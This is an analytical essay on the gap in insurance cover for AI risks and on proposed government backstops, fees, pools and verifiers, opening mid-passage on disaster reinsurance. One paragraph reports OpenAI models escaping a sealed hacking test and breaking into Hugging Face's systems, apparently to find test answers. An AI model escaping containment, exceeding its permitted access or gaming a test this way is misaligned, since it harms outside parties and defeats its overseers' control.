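Moss would replace such aid with federal reinsurance. Private insurers would have to include disaster cover in their property policies and could pass up to 80% of the risk to the government, along with the same share of the premium. An insurer that charged $3,000 for a risk worth $5,000 and passed on the full 80% would lose $400, so it would have a reason to price the risk properly, and the government would be paid at the same rate. The plan depends on insurers being free to charge what the risk costs, and California's insurers have not had that freedom since 1988.

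## The gap in cover for AI risk and the proposals for a state backstop

American insurers are asking state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies, much as they did with terrorism in early 2002, though no catastrophe has prompted them this time. The federal terrorism programme would not pay for an AI accident, because it covers only efforts to coerce the public or the government. Researchers, insurers and think tanks have therefore proposed several new backstops, most of them modelled on the nuclear and terrorism laws.

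### What business policies cover now

Insurers wrote most current business policies without considering generative AI. The policies neither mention nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. In 2026, RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' filings for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group has taken no position. A business with a silent policy may have to go to court to find out whether it has cover.

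Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. More than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites a report in The Information that state commissioners approved more than 80% of such requests.

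These figures show what insurers may do when policies come up for renewal, but nobody knows how many have done it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard exclusions.

Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An accountant sued over a bad tax return could lose cover because the client alleges that AI helped prepare it, even if it did not. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

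A CSIS grid compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance policy and shows no cover in 90 of the 112 boxes. That count overstates the problem because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and directors' liability insurance, for example, is not meant to pay for a defective product. But the grid does show a few risks that no standard policy covers.

### How much cover a business can buy

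Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has offered it since 2018 and pays when a system's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25m per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50m. AXA XL's policy is for companies that build or run their own models, and may not cover a company that only uses ChatGPT.

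The biggest AI developers can buy more cover, but not much more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a single copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

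The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase highlighted in Fortune by *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The statement about insurance is more informative because it fits the limits that insurers offer. Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, so it could pay a $1.5bn settlement but would be judgment-proof against $100bn of damages.

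Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5m because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000. The other $4.8m falls on the customer, or on its insurer if the insurer has not excluded AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and others protect customers against copyright claims, but generally not against claims for injury, defamation or discrimination.

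People outside these contracts are exposed too. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test in a sealed environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for $100m of computing power to strengthen the wider community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. A victim's own cyber policy might not pay for such a break-in if it covers only the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor.

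### Why insurers hold back

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, scored generative AI against nine tests of insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. AI failed three because the largest possible loss and the average loss were too big and customers knew much more about their own risk than insurers did. CSIS lists the same three failures in one place but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. The association's summary supports the first version. In its full report, the association expects AI claims to become frequent enough to analyse within a few years.

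The Geneva Association calls its scoring subjective, but the reasons behind it are sound. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 after its chatbot gave a wrong answer, while Anthropic's copyright case cost $1.5bn. The average of such losses is almost useless for setting a premium. Insurers also cannot easily see which model a customer uses, what the customer uses it for or who checks the results, so they struggle to charge careless customers more.

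The association surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions in six countries. More than 90% were interested in cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, which the association found surprisingly high. Businesses that had suffered severe AI failures were the most interested. That may be adverse selection, although a bad experience could also make a careful business want insurance. More than 60% of medium-sized and large businesses thought they already had cover. Some of them are probably relying on policies that don't mention AI, and their insurers would dispute the claims.

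Insurers often justify their caution by pointing to lawsuits. American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS cites from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. But RAND found that 150 of the 249 generative AI cases in one database, or 60%, concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models. Those cases are a good reason to be wary of insuring developers, but a much weaker reason to exclude an ordinary business that uses a chatbot.

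### How one faulty model produces thousands of claims

Missing data and hidden information make AI expensive to insure, though both problems may ease with time. Correlated losses are harder to deal with. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Thousands of businesses in unrelated industries therefore depend on the same few systems.

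Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1m each, and 3,000 of them use the same AI model. In an ordinary year, 1% of the 10,000 have unrelated AI failures that use up their cover. Then the model's developer releases a faulty update.

| What goes wrong | Claims | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures in a year | 100 | $100m |
| The update harms a tenth of the model's users | 300 | $300m |
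| The update harms all of the model's users | 3,000 | $3bn |

The worst case costs as much as 30 ordinary years. Signing up another 10,000 businesses would not help if they used the same three suppliers in the same proportions. Reinsurance would help less than usual, because the reinsurer's other clients would also be insuring users of the same models. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

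The worst case is unlikely, since businesses use a model for different tasks and some would notice the fault before it did much damage. But RAND lists other causes that could affect many customers at once, including an attack that works against many AI systems and a court ruling that suddenly makes a common practice unlawful. Such a ruling could affect businesses that used different models and apply to years of past conduct.

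In AIUC's plan, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. This would leave out the main source of correlated losses, even though AIUC has more reason than almost anyone to think AI is insurable.

### The case that the market will manage

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think the worry about AI insurance is overdone. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover many AI claims, and predict that insurers will gradually sell more policies that expressly cover AI. Cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.6bn business in the United States. They also recommend treating each kind of liability separately, because trouble insuring one kind, such as copyright claims, need not affect cover for another, such as bodily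 injury.

This argument is persuasive for everyday losses. Several insurers began selling AI cover without government help, and existing limits are high enough to pay for most chatbot mistakes. Trout and colleagues also think businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent for how quickly AI cover might develop and whether it would improve safety. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. It also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

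The cyber market is weakest as a precedent for catastrophes, because insurers still exclude attacks backed by foreign governments even though the market has grown. Trout and colleagues think that AI-assisted weapons attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems will need special institutions, possibly including a government backstop. The optimists and the advocates of a backstop therefore disagree less than they seem to, because most of the proposals concern losses far larger than a normal business policy would pay.

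### Backstops for debt and backstops for damage

The word "backstop" had already caused an argument over a different risk in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

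A loan guarantee pays lenders when a company cannot repay them, perhaps because its product did not sell, whereas a liability backstop pays when the product harms somebody. A loan guarantee encourages a company to borrow too much, and a liability backstop may encourage it to release a product too soon. Opposing one is no reason to oppose the other, although after a catastrophe a developer's lenders and its victims might both ask the government for money.

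### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. An insurer with its own money at stake would inspect a developer before agreeing to cover it, and would charge more or refuse if the precautions were poor. A developer that could not get cover would have to improve its precautions or stop.

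CSIS objects that the nuclear law applies to about a hundred reactors at known sites, under one regulator, whereas AI harm can arise wherever any of thousands of businesses uses a model. Putting the duty to insure on the few companies that train the largest models would partly answer this objection, but deciding how much cover to require is harder. If insurers will sell a developer only $300m of cover, requiring that amount would do little about catastrophes, while requiring $20bn would amount to a ban.

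*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for only certain uses of AI. It also recommends strict liability for some harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It proposes looser rules for technologies demonstrably safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars.

### A fee on every training run

The most elaborate proposal makes the government the insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would require every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout prefers this to federal reinsurance because the government could use the fee to influence developers directly, without an insurer in between.

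The fee would depend on the expected harm. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely it was. If the experts put the chance of a training run causing a $500bn disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $50m. A fee of that size would give the developer a reason to spend up to $25m on halving the risk.

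Experts may answer carelessly, and those who work for developers have a reason to lie. Trout would therefore pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. Respondents typically predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each yes then scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. People tend to expect their own opinion to be more common than others think it is, so their best guess at which answer will be more common than predicted is the one they believe. This works only if they expect most of the others to answer honestly, so most respondents would be independent experts. The government could also leave out a developer's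 own estimates when calculating that developer's fee.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research that developers chose. For each project, the government would add up the square roots of the developers' contributions, square the total, and pay the difference between that figure and what the developers gave. If four developers gave a project $1m each, it would receive $16m, of which the government would pay $12m. If one developer gave the whole $4m, the government would add nothing. The formula would favour projects that several developers find useful, but it would also give developers a reason to collude or to split one contribution into several.

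The proposal has two weak points. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. Unless the survey also covers each developer's precautions, a careful company would pay the same as a careless one that trained an equally large model. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee for the same fault. Trout also concedes that no government could pay compensation after a disaster that destroyed civilisation. For those risks the programme would in effect be a tax on dangerous activity, and the fee would matter more than the promise of compensation.

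### Layers of private and public money

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* came out in July 2026 with 37 authors, from AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and several universities. Its plan for catastrophes follows the nuclear law, with layers that pay in turn. CSIS gives the sizes as roughly $500m of private cover, and then a pool in the low tens of billions that the industry would fund. The government would pay only above that. If the pool held $20bn, the cost would divide like this:

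| Total loss | Private cover | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | None | None |
| $10bn | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | None |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $20bn | $79.5bn |

The industry would pay for everything up to $20.5bn, and the state would still bear most of a $100bn disaster. Trout and colleagues argue that arranging this in advance would limit the wider damage. They estimate that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers then withdrew cover, as they did after September 2001. Much of the extra cost comes from assuming that insurers would panic.

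Other options include a mutual insurer owned by the developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The terrorism pools in Britain and France already use these bonds. The money sits in a separate account from the start, so it is available even if the insurer fails. But a bond needs a trigger that nobody can dispute, and it would be much harder to agree on whether a model had caused a financial crash than to measure a hurricane's wind speed.

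AIUC sells AI insurance and would gain from more shared data, common standards and a government layer of cover above its own. Developers would gain from a limit on their liability, if the law included one. The report states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so their affiliations should not count as support from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Collecting the data first

CSIS also wants a layered federal backstop, but only after three cheaper steps. The first is a national database of AI incidents, partly modelled on the system through which American pilots report near misses. Pilots report anonymously and get some protection from punishment, so they file tens of thousands of reports a year. Businesses would report ordinary AI failures on similar terms, and a new law would require reports of severe ones.

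State and federal officials would then identify the losses that insurers exclude, and set a deadline for every insurer to declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019. States would also license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers could rely on their findings.

Congress would draft the backstop in the meantime and decide on its size once the data existed. The law would define which model failures counted, how large the losses had to be and which official could certify them. CSIS cites the dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an act of war had caused a $1.4bn loss.

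CSIS uses the nuclear law as its model and describes it as having the government cover losses above the industry's layers, but large reactors have had no federal indemnity since 1982. CSIS also claims that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, but taxpayers would still carry the risk, as they do for terrorism.

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper, and a member of Fathom's staff is an author of the AIUC report, which is a reason to be cautious about the case for verifiers. The case for the database has wider support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, also want regulators to require standard incident data.

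### China's support for insurers

China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI as a priority. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised policies, with pilots around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area in the south. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation.

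Premiums for technology insurance in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the insurance industry as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines, so it is not evidence that they work. As CSIS describes them, the guidelines would help businesses insure ordinary losses but do not promise that the state will pay for a catastrophe.

### American policy on liability

The Trump administration has favoured light regulation of AI. According to CSIS, the federal government had taken no position by August 2026 on whether it wanted more AI insurance or less. The most detailed federal proposal was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. It would require developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed verifier if their annual revenue exceeds $500m, and would fine violations up to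 $1m a day. For three years, it would also stop states from passing their own rules on how companies develop AI, though they could still regulate how people use it.

Connecticut passed a law in June that lets a company use a licensed verifier's approval as evidence in court, under a pilot program that starts in July 2027. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a verified company was not liable for the harms the verifier had checked for, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check.

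These laws would make AI easier to insure partly by reducing what companies owe. If Ohio's bill passed, a verified company would need less cover, and some people its AI harmed would receive nothing. Strict liability would make AI harder to insure, because more victims would win their claims and companies would need more cover than insurers now sell.

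## What the record implies for an AI backstop

Suppose an AI developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100bn, and a safeguard costing $20m a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut expected losses by $50m a year, so society should want it. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any rare, enormous loss.

A developer with $30bn of assets could not pay most of that loss, so without insurance or a backstop the safeguard saves it only $15m a year. That is less than the safeguard's $20m cost, so a developer that considers only money would not adopt it. The developer would need $40bn of assets to break even on the safeguard.

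Under a layered backstop like the one CSIS and Trout and colleagues have in mind, the developer would bear the first $500m of a $100bn loss, five developers would share the next $20bn equally, and the government would pay the remaining $79.5bn.

| What the developer faces | Most it can lose in a disaster | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $30bn | $15m |
| $500m retention, government pays the rest | $0.5bn | $0.25m |
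| $500m retention and a $4bn share of the pool | $4.5bn | $2.25m |
| The same, plus a fully risk-based fee for the government's layer | $4.5bn | $42m |

Even without a backstop, the developer did too little to reduce risk, and a free backstop leaves it with less than a sixth of its original incentive to do so. A fee based on computing power alone would not change that. If the developer bought the safeguard, a fully risk-based fee would fall by $39.75m, the drop in what the government expects to pay, so the developer would buy it.

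The government could instead require the safeguard, but a rule works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 transparency law caps penalties at $1m, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. A company would not spend $20m a year on a safeguard to avoid a $1m fine, but the fines of up to $1m a day in the draft Great American AI Act would be enough to make it comply.

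The example omits the loss of the reactor itself, which reactor owners feared most. An AI model still works after it harms strangers, but a regulator could impose a similar loss by suspending it. Anthropic took in about $90m a day in the first half of 2026, so suspending all its models for a month would cost it about $2.7bn in revenue. At the odds in the example, that threat would add only $1.35m a year to the value of the safeguard. It would add much more if regulators also suspended models after near misses, which happen far more often than disasters.

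### Deployers and developers

Thousands of businesses deploy AI models, and a handful of companies build the most capable ones. Deployers mostly face losses that they or an insurer could pay, so the main problem in insuring them is adverse selection. Trout and colleagues compare two companies whose voice agents give customers financial advice. One filters the agent's answers and has people supervise it, and the other does neither. An insurer that cannot tell them apart may lose the careful one as a customer.

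*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a portfolio of businesses that use AI agents. When the insurer set one price per product, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Basing prices on the agent's log and on what the customer stood to lose cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The researchers chose the simulated losses, so the dollar figures are illustrative. But the early crop programme had the same problem because it charged county averages.

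Better pricing only determines who pays for losses. In a separate test on 1,000 real logs of coding agents, Xu and colleagues estimated that intervening before a risky step, for instance by asking a person to review it, would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

Deployers need insurers that can see how they use AI. The government has a role only when one faulty model harms many deployers at once. Xu and colleagues conclude that even an insurer that prices its policies very well needs limits, reinsurance or a public backstop for that risk.

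Free reinsurance against model failures would reward an insurer whose customers all used the same model, just as free terrorism cover rewards insurers for concentrating their policies in one place. A government that offers reinsurance against model failures should charge an insurer more as its customers come to depend on fewer suppliers.

Developers have a different problem. They could not pay the full damages from a catastrophe, so they have little reason to buy cover for one, as Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Most of the hard design choices concern developers.

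### Who must join

American farmers join crop insurance because taxpayers pay about two-thirds of the premium. AI developers would have even less reason to join voluntarily, since catastrophe cover mostly protects other people. The record therefore supports requiring the few companies that train the most capable models to join, as the owners of large reactors must. Joining can be voluntary for deployers, because most have assets of their own to protect.

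Compulsory insurance needs liability behind it, because a company that doesn't have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure. Researchers made this point in comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

Trout warns against a broad, shallow mandate that would make many companies buy a little cover for routine losses. He prefers a narrow one that makes a few developers insure the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude and bars them from using captive insurers. The terrorism programme, which lets captives pass most of a large loss to the Treasury, supports his case against captives.

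Insurers might refuse to sell such cover, or charge so much that only the richest developers could stay in business. Trout suggests that if insurers refuse, the government should make them offer cover through a joint company, like the pool that insures nuclear reactors. On high premiums, Weil replies that the system is working if the premium forces a developer to slow down or change course. That is convincing when the premium reflects the danger, but a premium that is high because insurers are guessing would stop careful developers as well as careless ones.

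### What to charge

The thrifts paid a flat premium, and the old nuclear fee varied only with the size of the reactor, so neither rewarded care. An AI developer's fee should fall when the developer adds a good safeguard and rise when it takes on a new risk.

AI makes this harder because the risk changes so fast. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can finish unaided doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. The survey scheme Trout proposed in 2024 would fix the fee scale for perhaps a year, so by the end developers could be paying fees based on an outdated estimate of the risk. Weil would have insurers write yearly policies but reset the premium whenever a developer starts a major training run, releases a model for anyone to download, or builds one with abilities beyond those evaluators have tested.

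Many insurers doubt that anyone can measure the risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that standard tests of AI models measure their ability on fixed tasks and do not give insurers the information they need (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Reinsurers therefore add a margin for uncertainty. Weil sees some benefit in that margin because developers could reduce it by making their systems easier to examine. Trout adds that even a crude price, based on a company's size or how widely people use its products, discourages the company from taking too much risk.

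Both replies have merit, but a fee based only on size doesn't reward the developer in the example for its safeguard. Until someone can price precautions, the government will have to require the important ones. Meanwhile, the fee can discourage developers from expanding faster than the risk justifies.

Politicians will also want to cut the fee. If five developers each carry a 0.1% annual risk of disaster, the fund has about a 90% chance of going twenty years without one. Congress stopped charging most banks for deposit insurance in the 1990s after a much shorter calm. A minimum fee that applies regardless of the fund's balance would provide some protection, though Congress could repeal it.

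### How much the developer keeps

A retention alone would have to reach $40bn to make the safeguard worth buying, and the developer doesn't own that much. A smaller retention is still useful, because small accidents are more common than disasters and the developer bears their full cost. If the same safeguard also removed a 5% annual chance of a $400m accident, it would save the developer another $20m a year on average and pay for itself.

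The retention should depend on how much the developer can afford to lose. The terrorism programme bases the retention on premiums, which is why captives keep so little of their own risk.

A large retention could push a struggling company to gamble as the thrifts did. Trout describes start-ups that spend capital at extraordinary rates while promising investors very fast growth, and a company with little left to lose has little reason to be careful. Bank regulation suggests a remedy. The law could require each developer to hold its retention in cash or government bonds in a separate account, and regulators could stop new training runs when the account fell short. Regulators often acted too late under the 1991 banking rules because the rules relied on the reported value of loans, but a cash balance is much easier to check.

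### An industry pool

Sharing losses helped persuade nuclear owners to monitor one another. There are even fewer AI developers, and their staff are well placed to recognise carelessness at a rival. In the example, when one developer adopts the safeguard, the other four together save $8m a year, which would pay for many inspectors. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research.

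Competition is the main obstacle, because AI developers, unlike the power companies of the 1980s, want the same customers. An engineer who inspected a rival's laboratory might take its secrets back to their own employer, though the mutual could avoid this by employing its own inspectors. Established members could also use safety standards to keep out newcomers. Trout notes that federal law exempts insurers from much antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily.

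A pool with so few members is also less reliable. A reactor owner owes at most about $166m per reactor, spread over nearly seven years, while each developer in the example would owe $4bn. A disaster big enough to drain the pool would probably cut every developer's sales and share price just when they had to pay. An AI pool should therefore collect much of its money in advance. Five developers could build up $20bn over ten years by paying $400m a year each.

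Catastrophe bonds could supply part of the money sooner. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an AI Frontiers article, lists hedge funds among the likely buyers. But Trout and colleagues point out that the bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Someone would still have to assess the risk before investors bought them.

### When the government pays

An official can certify an act of terrorism only after establishing the attackers' motive. With AI, even the cause of a loss may stay unknown. Schwarcz and Wolff describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the code that exploits it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, so a trigger that required proof of it would leave them without federal help.

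A trigger based on the size of the loss avoids some of this, but the law must still define what counts as a single event. Suppose a faulty update leads to 3,000 claims of $1m each, and the government pays losses above $1bn per event. It pays $2bn if the law treats the update as one event, and nothing if it treats each claim as a separate event. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers define in their policies what links such claims, and a statute would need the same definition.

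A trigger that depends only on the size of the loss could make taxpayers pay for ordinary crime and bad software. The lower layers limit this danger, because the government in the example pays nothing until losses pass $20.5bn, and few ordinary crimes cause losses near that size.

Officials could test the definitions before they need them. Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as the Treasury already requires for terrorist attacks. The exercise doesn't need a loss history, which AI insurers lack. It would also show which policies would pay and which losses would fall outside every definition.

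### Who could judge a developer's precautions

Government inspectors can demand access and shut a company down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used both powers. In Ohio, however, examiners found the trouble at Home State years before it failed, and their superiors did not act. Governments also have information that nobody else has. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

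Surveying experts would be cheaper. Trout argues that a survey lets developers reveal how dangerous they think the technology is without giving away their secrets. A survey could reasonably set the general level of the fee, but it would be a poor way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because most of the experts would never have seen inside either company.

Licensed private verifiers have the most political support. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft, would require the largest developers to hire one. Weil objects that a verifier that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that developers will look for the most lenient verifier. The state could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but detecting them would require the expertise that the state lacked when it turned to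 verifiers.

Supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical goods since 1894. Weil points out that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed it in its early decades. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but a faulty product would usually hurt their own customers, who therefore want strict testing. When an AI model attacks a stranger's computers, the developer and its customers may not be harmed.

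CSIS points to state licensing and replies that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that separate bodies would build the system, test it and set the standard. A Fathom author makes a similar defence in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

Separating the roles would stop developers from writing their own standard, but they would still pick their own testers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a simple fix: an independent fund chooses and pays the assessors, instead of the company being assessed. An industry pool could do the same, and it would have a financial reason to choose strict assessors.

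Weil would rather have insurers do the checking, since they pay when they get it wrong. Cyber insurance's failure to improve security is a warning against relying on insurers for this. Schwarcz and Wolff trace that failure to several causes. Most companies did not have to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims soared in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

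Insurers also judged customers mainly by questionnaires, which missed details such as how well a company had set up its encryption. Stricter checks might have driven customers to rivals. Most premiums were based on revenue or industry rather than security, so a company that spent heavily on protecting itself paid about the same as a careless one of the same size. After an attack, the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the report. Insurers then lost the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

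Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to require measures such as multi-factor authentication. This is progress, though it took about two decades. The cyber record is probably a better guide to insuring deployers, who are numerous and pay modest premiums, than to insuring developers. Developers are few and large, and an insurer with five enormous customers can afford to keep engineers at each of them.

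Even so, a private insurer would consider only the losses in its own layer. If it covered the first $500m in the example, the safeguard would save it $0.25m a year, so it would have no reason to insist on a precaution that cost $20m. Weil accepts that insurers are themselves judgment-proof against the largest disasters. He would make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks not reflected in the premium. The most important inspectors should therefore work for the pool and the government, which would pay the most.

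### When the programme should end

Renewal deadlines helped Congress make reactor owners pay more, but lapses and doubts about renewal have disrupted flood and terrorism cover. An AI programme that expired every few years might lapse soon after a disaster, when insurers most wanted to leave. A fixed 40-year term like the nuclear law's would suit AI even less, because the technology changes so quickly.

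Trout recommends either an expiry date or a mechanism that moves more of the risk to private firms over time. The mechanism has the better record, as the nuclear law showed. If a $20bn AI pool grew by 25% a year, it would pass $100bn in the eighth year, enough to pay for the whole disaster in the example.

A formula written in 2027 could go badly wrong by 2035, for instance if the industry shrank and could not fill the pool. Congress could let a regulator slow the growth for a stated reason, but reserve for itself the power to cut what developers pay. It could also copy the nuclear law by applying the expiry date only to new models, so that models already in use would stay covered after a lapse.

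### The case for no backstop

The opening example also gives the best argument against any backstop. Without a programme, the developer had a $15m incentive to buy the safeguard, but with a free one the incentive fell to $2.25m. A developer with $60bn of assets would have had a $30m incentive and would have bought the safeguard without the backstop, but not with it. Congress has struggled to make flood and deposit insurance prices follow risk. If it had the same trouble with AI, and did not require the safeguards either, developers would take more care without a programme.

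Opponents of a backstop would rely on the courts instead. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's carelessness did little harm but carried a 1% chance of a $100bn disaster, a court could award $1bn, which a company unable to pay $100bn could still pay.

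Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess the odds, and that developers might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. The last problem affects every kind of liability. The guesswork is a more serious objection, but a government setting a risk-based fee would have to guess the same odds.

A policy of no backstop also depends on the government refusing help after a disaster, and Trout and colleagues argue that no state can credibly promise to do that. But the effect on the developer's incentive to take care depends on whether the government helps the victims or rescues the developer. If the government compensates victims only after taking everything the developer owns, the developer can still lose $30bn, and the safeguard is still worth $15m a year to it. If the government saves the developer because too many businesses depend on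 its models, the incentive shrinks, and the developer will have paid nothing for the protection. A law could commit the government to protecting victims but not owners, as regulators protected depositors but not shareholders at Silicon Valley Bank.

That commitment would be cheaper than a backstop and easier to design, but it would leave taxpayers to pay the victims with no money set aside. Trout and colleagues point out that a government that agrees in advance to pay can ask for premiums, security measures and openness in return. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the government would enforce those conditions.

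### Losses that no state could pay

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50bn, and almost none for larger ones. Governments can cover larger losses, but their capacity is also limited. The report puts American losses from the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $20 trillion in 2026 dollars, about two-thirds of the country's annual output. After a disaster of that size, the government would have to tax or borrow from many of the same people it was compensating.

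A fee can still take such losses into account. A 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a $20 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $200m a year, twice that of the $100bn disaster in the example. A fee that counted only the losses the government could afford would leave out two-thirds of the expected harm. But nobody can confidently distinguish a 1-in-100,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, so the fee could be wrong by a factor of ten.

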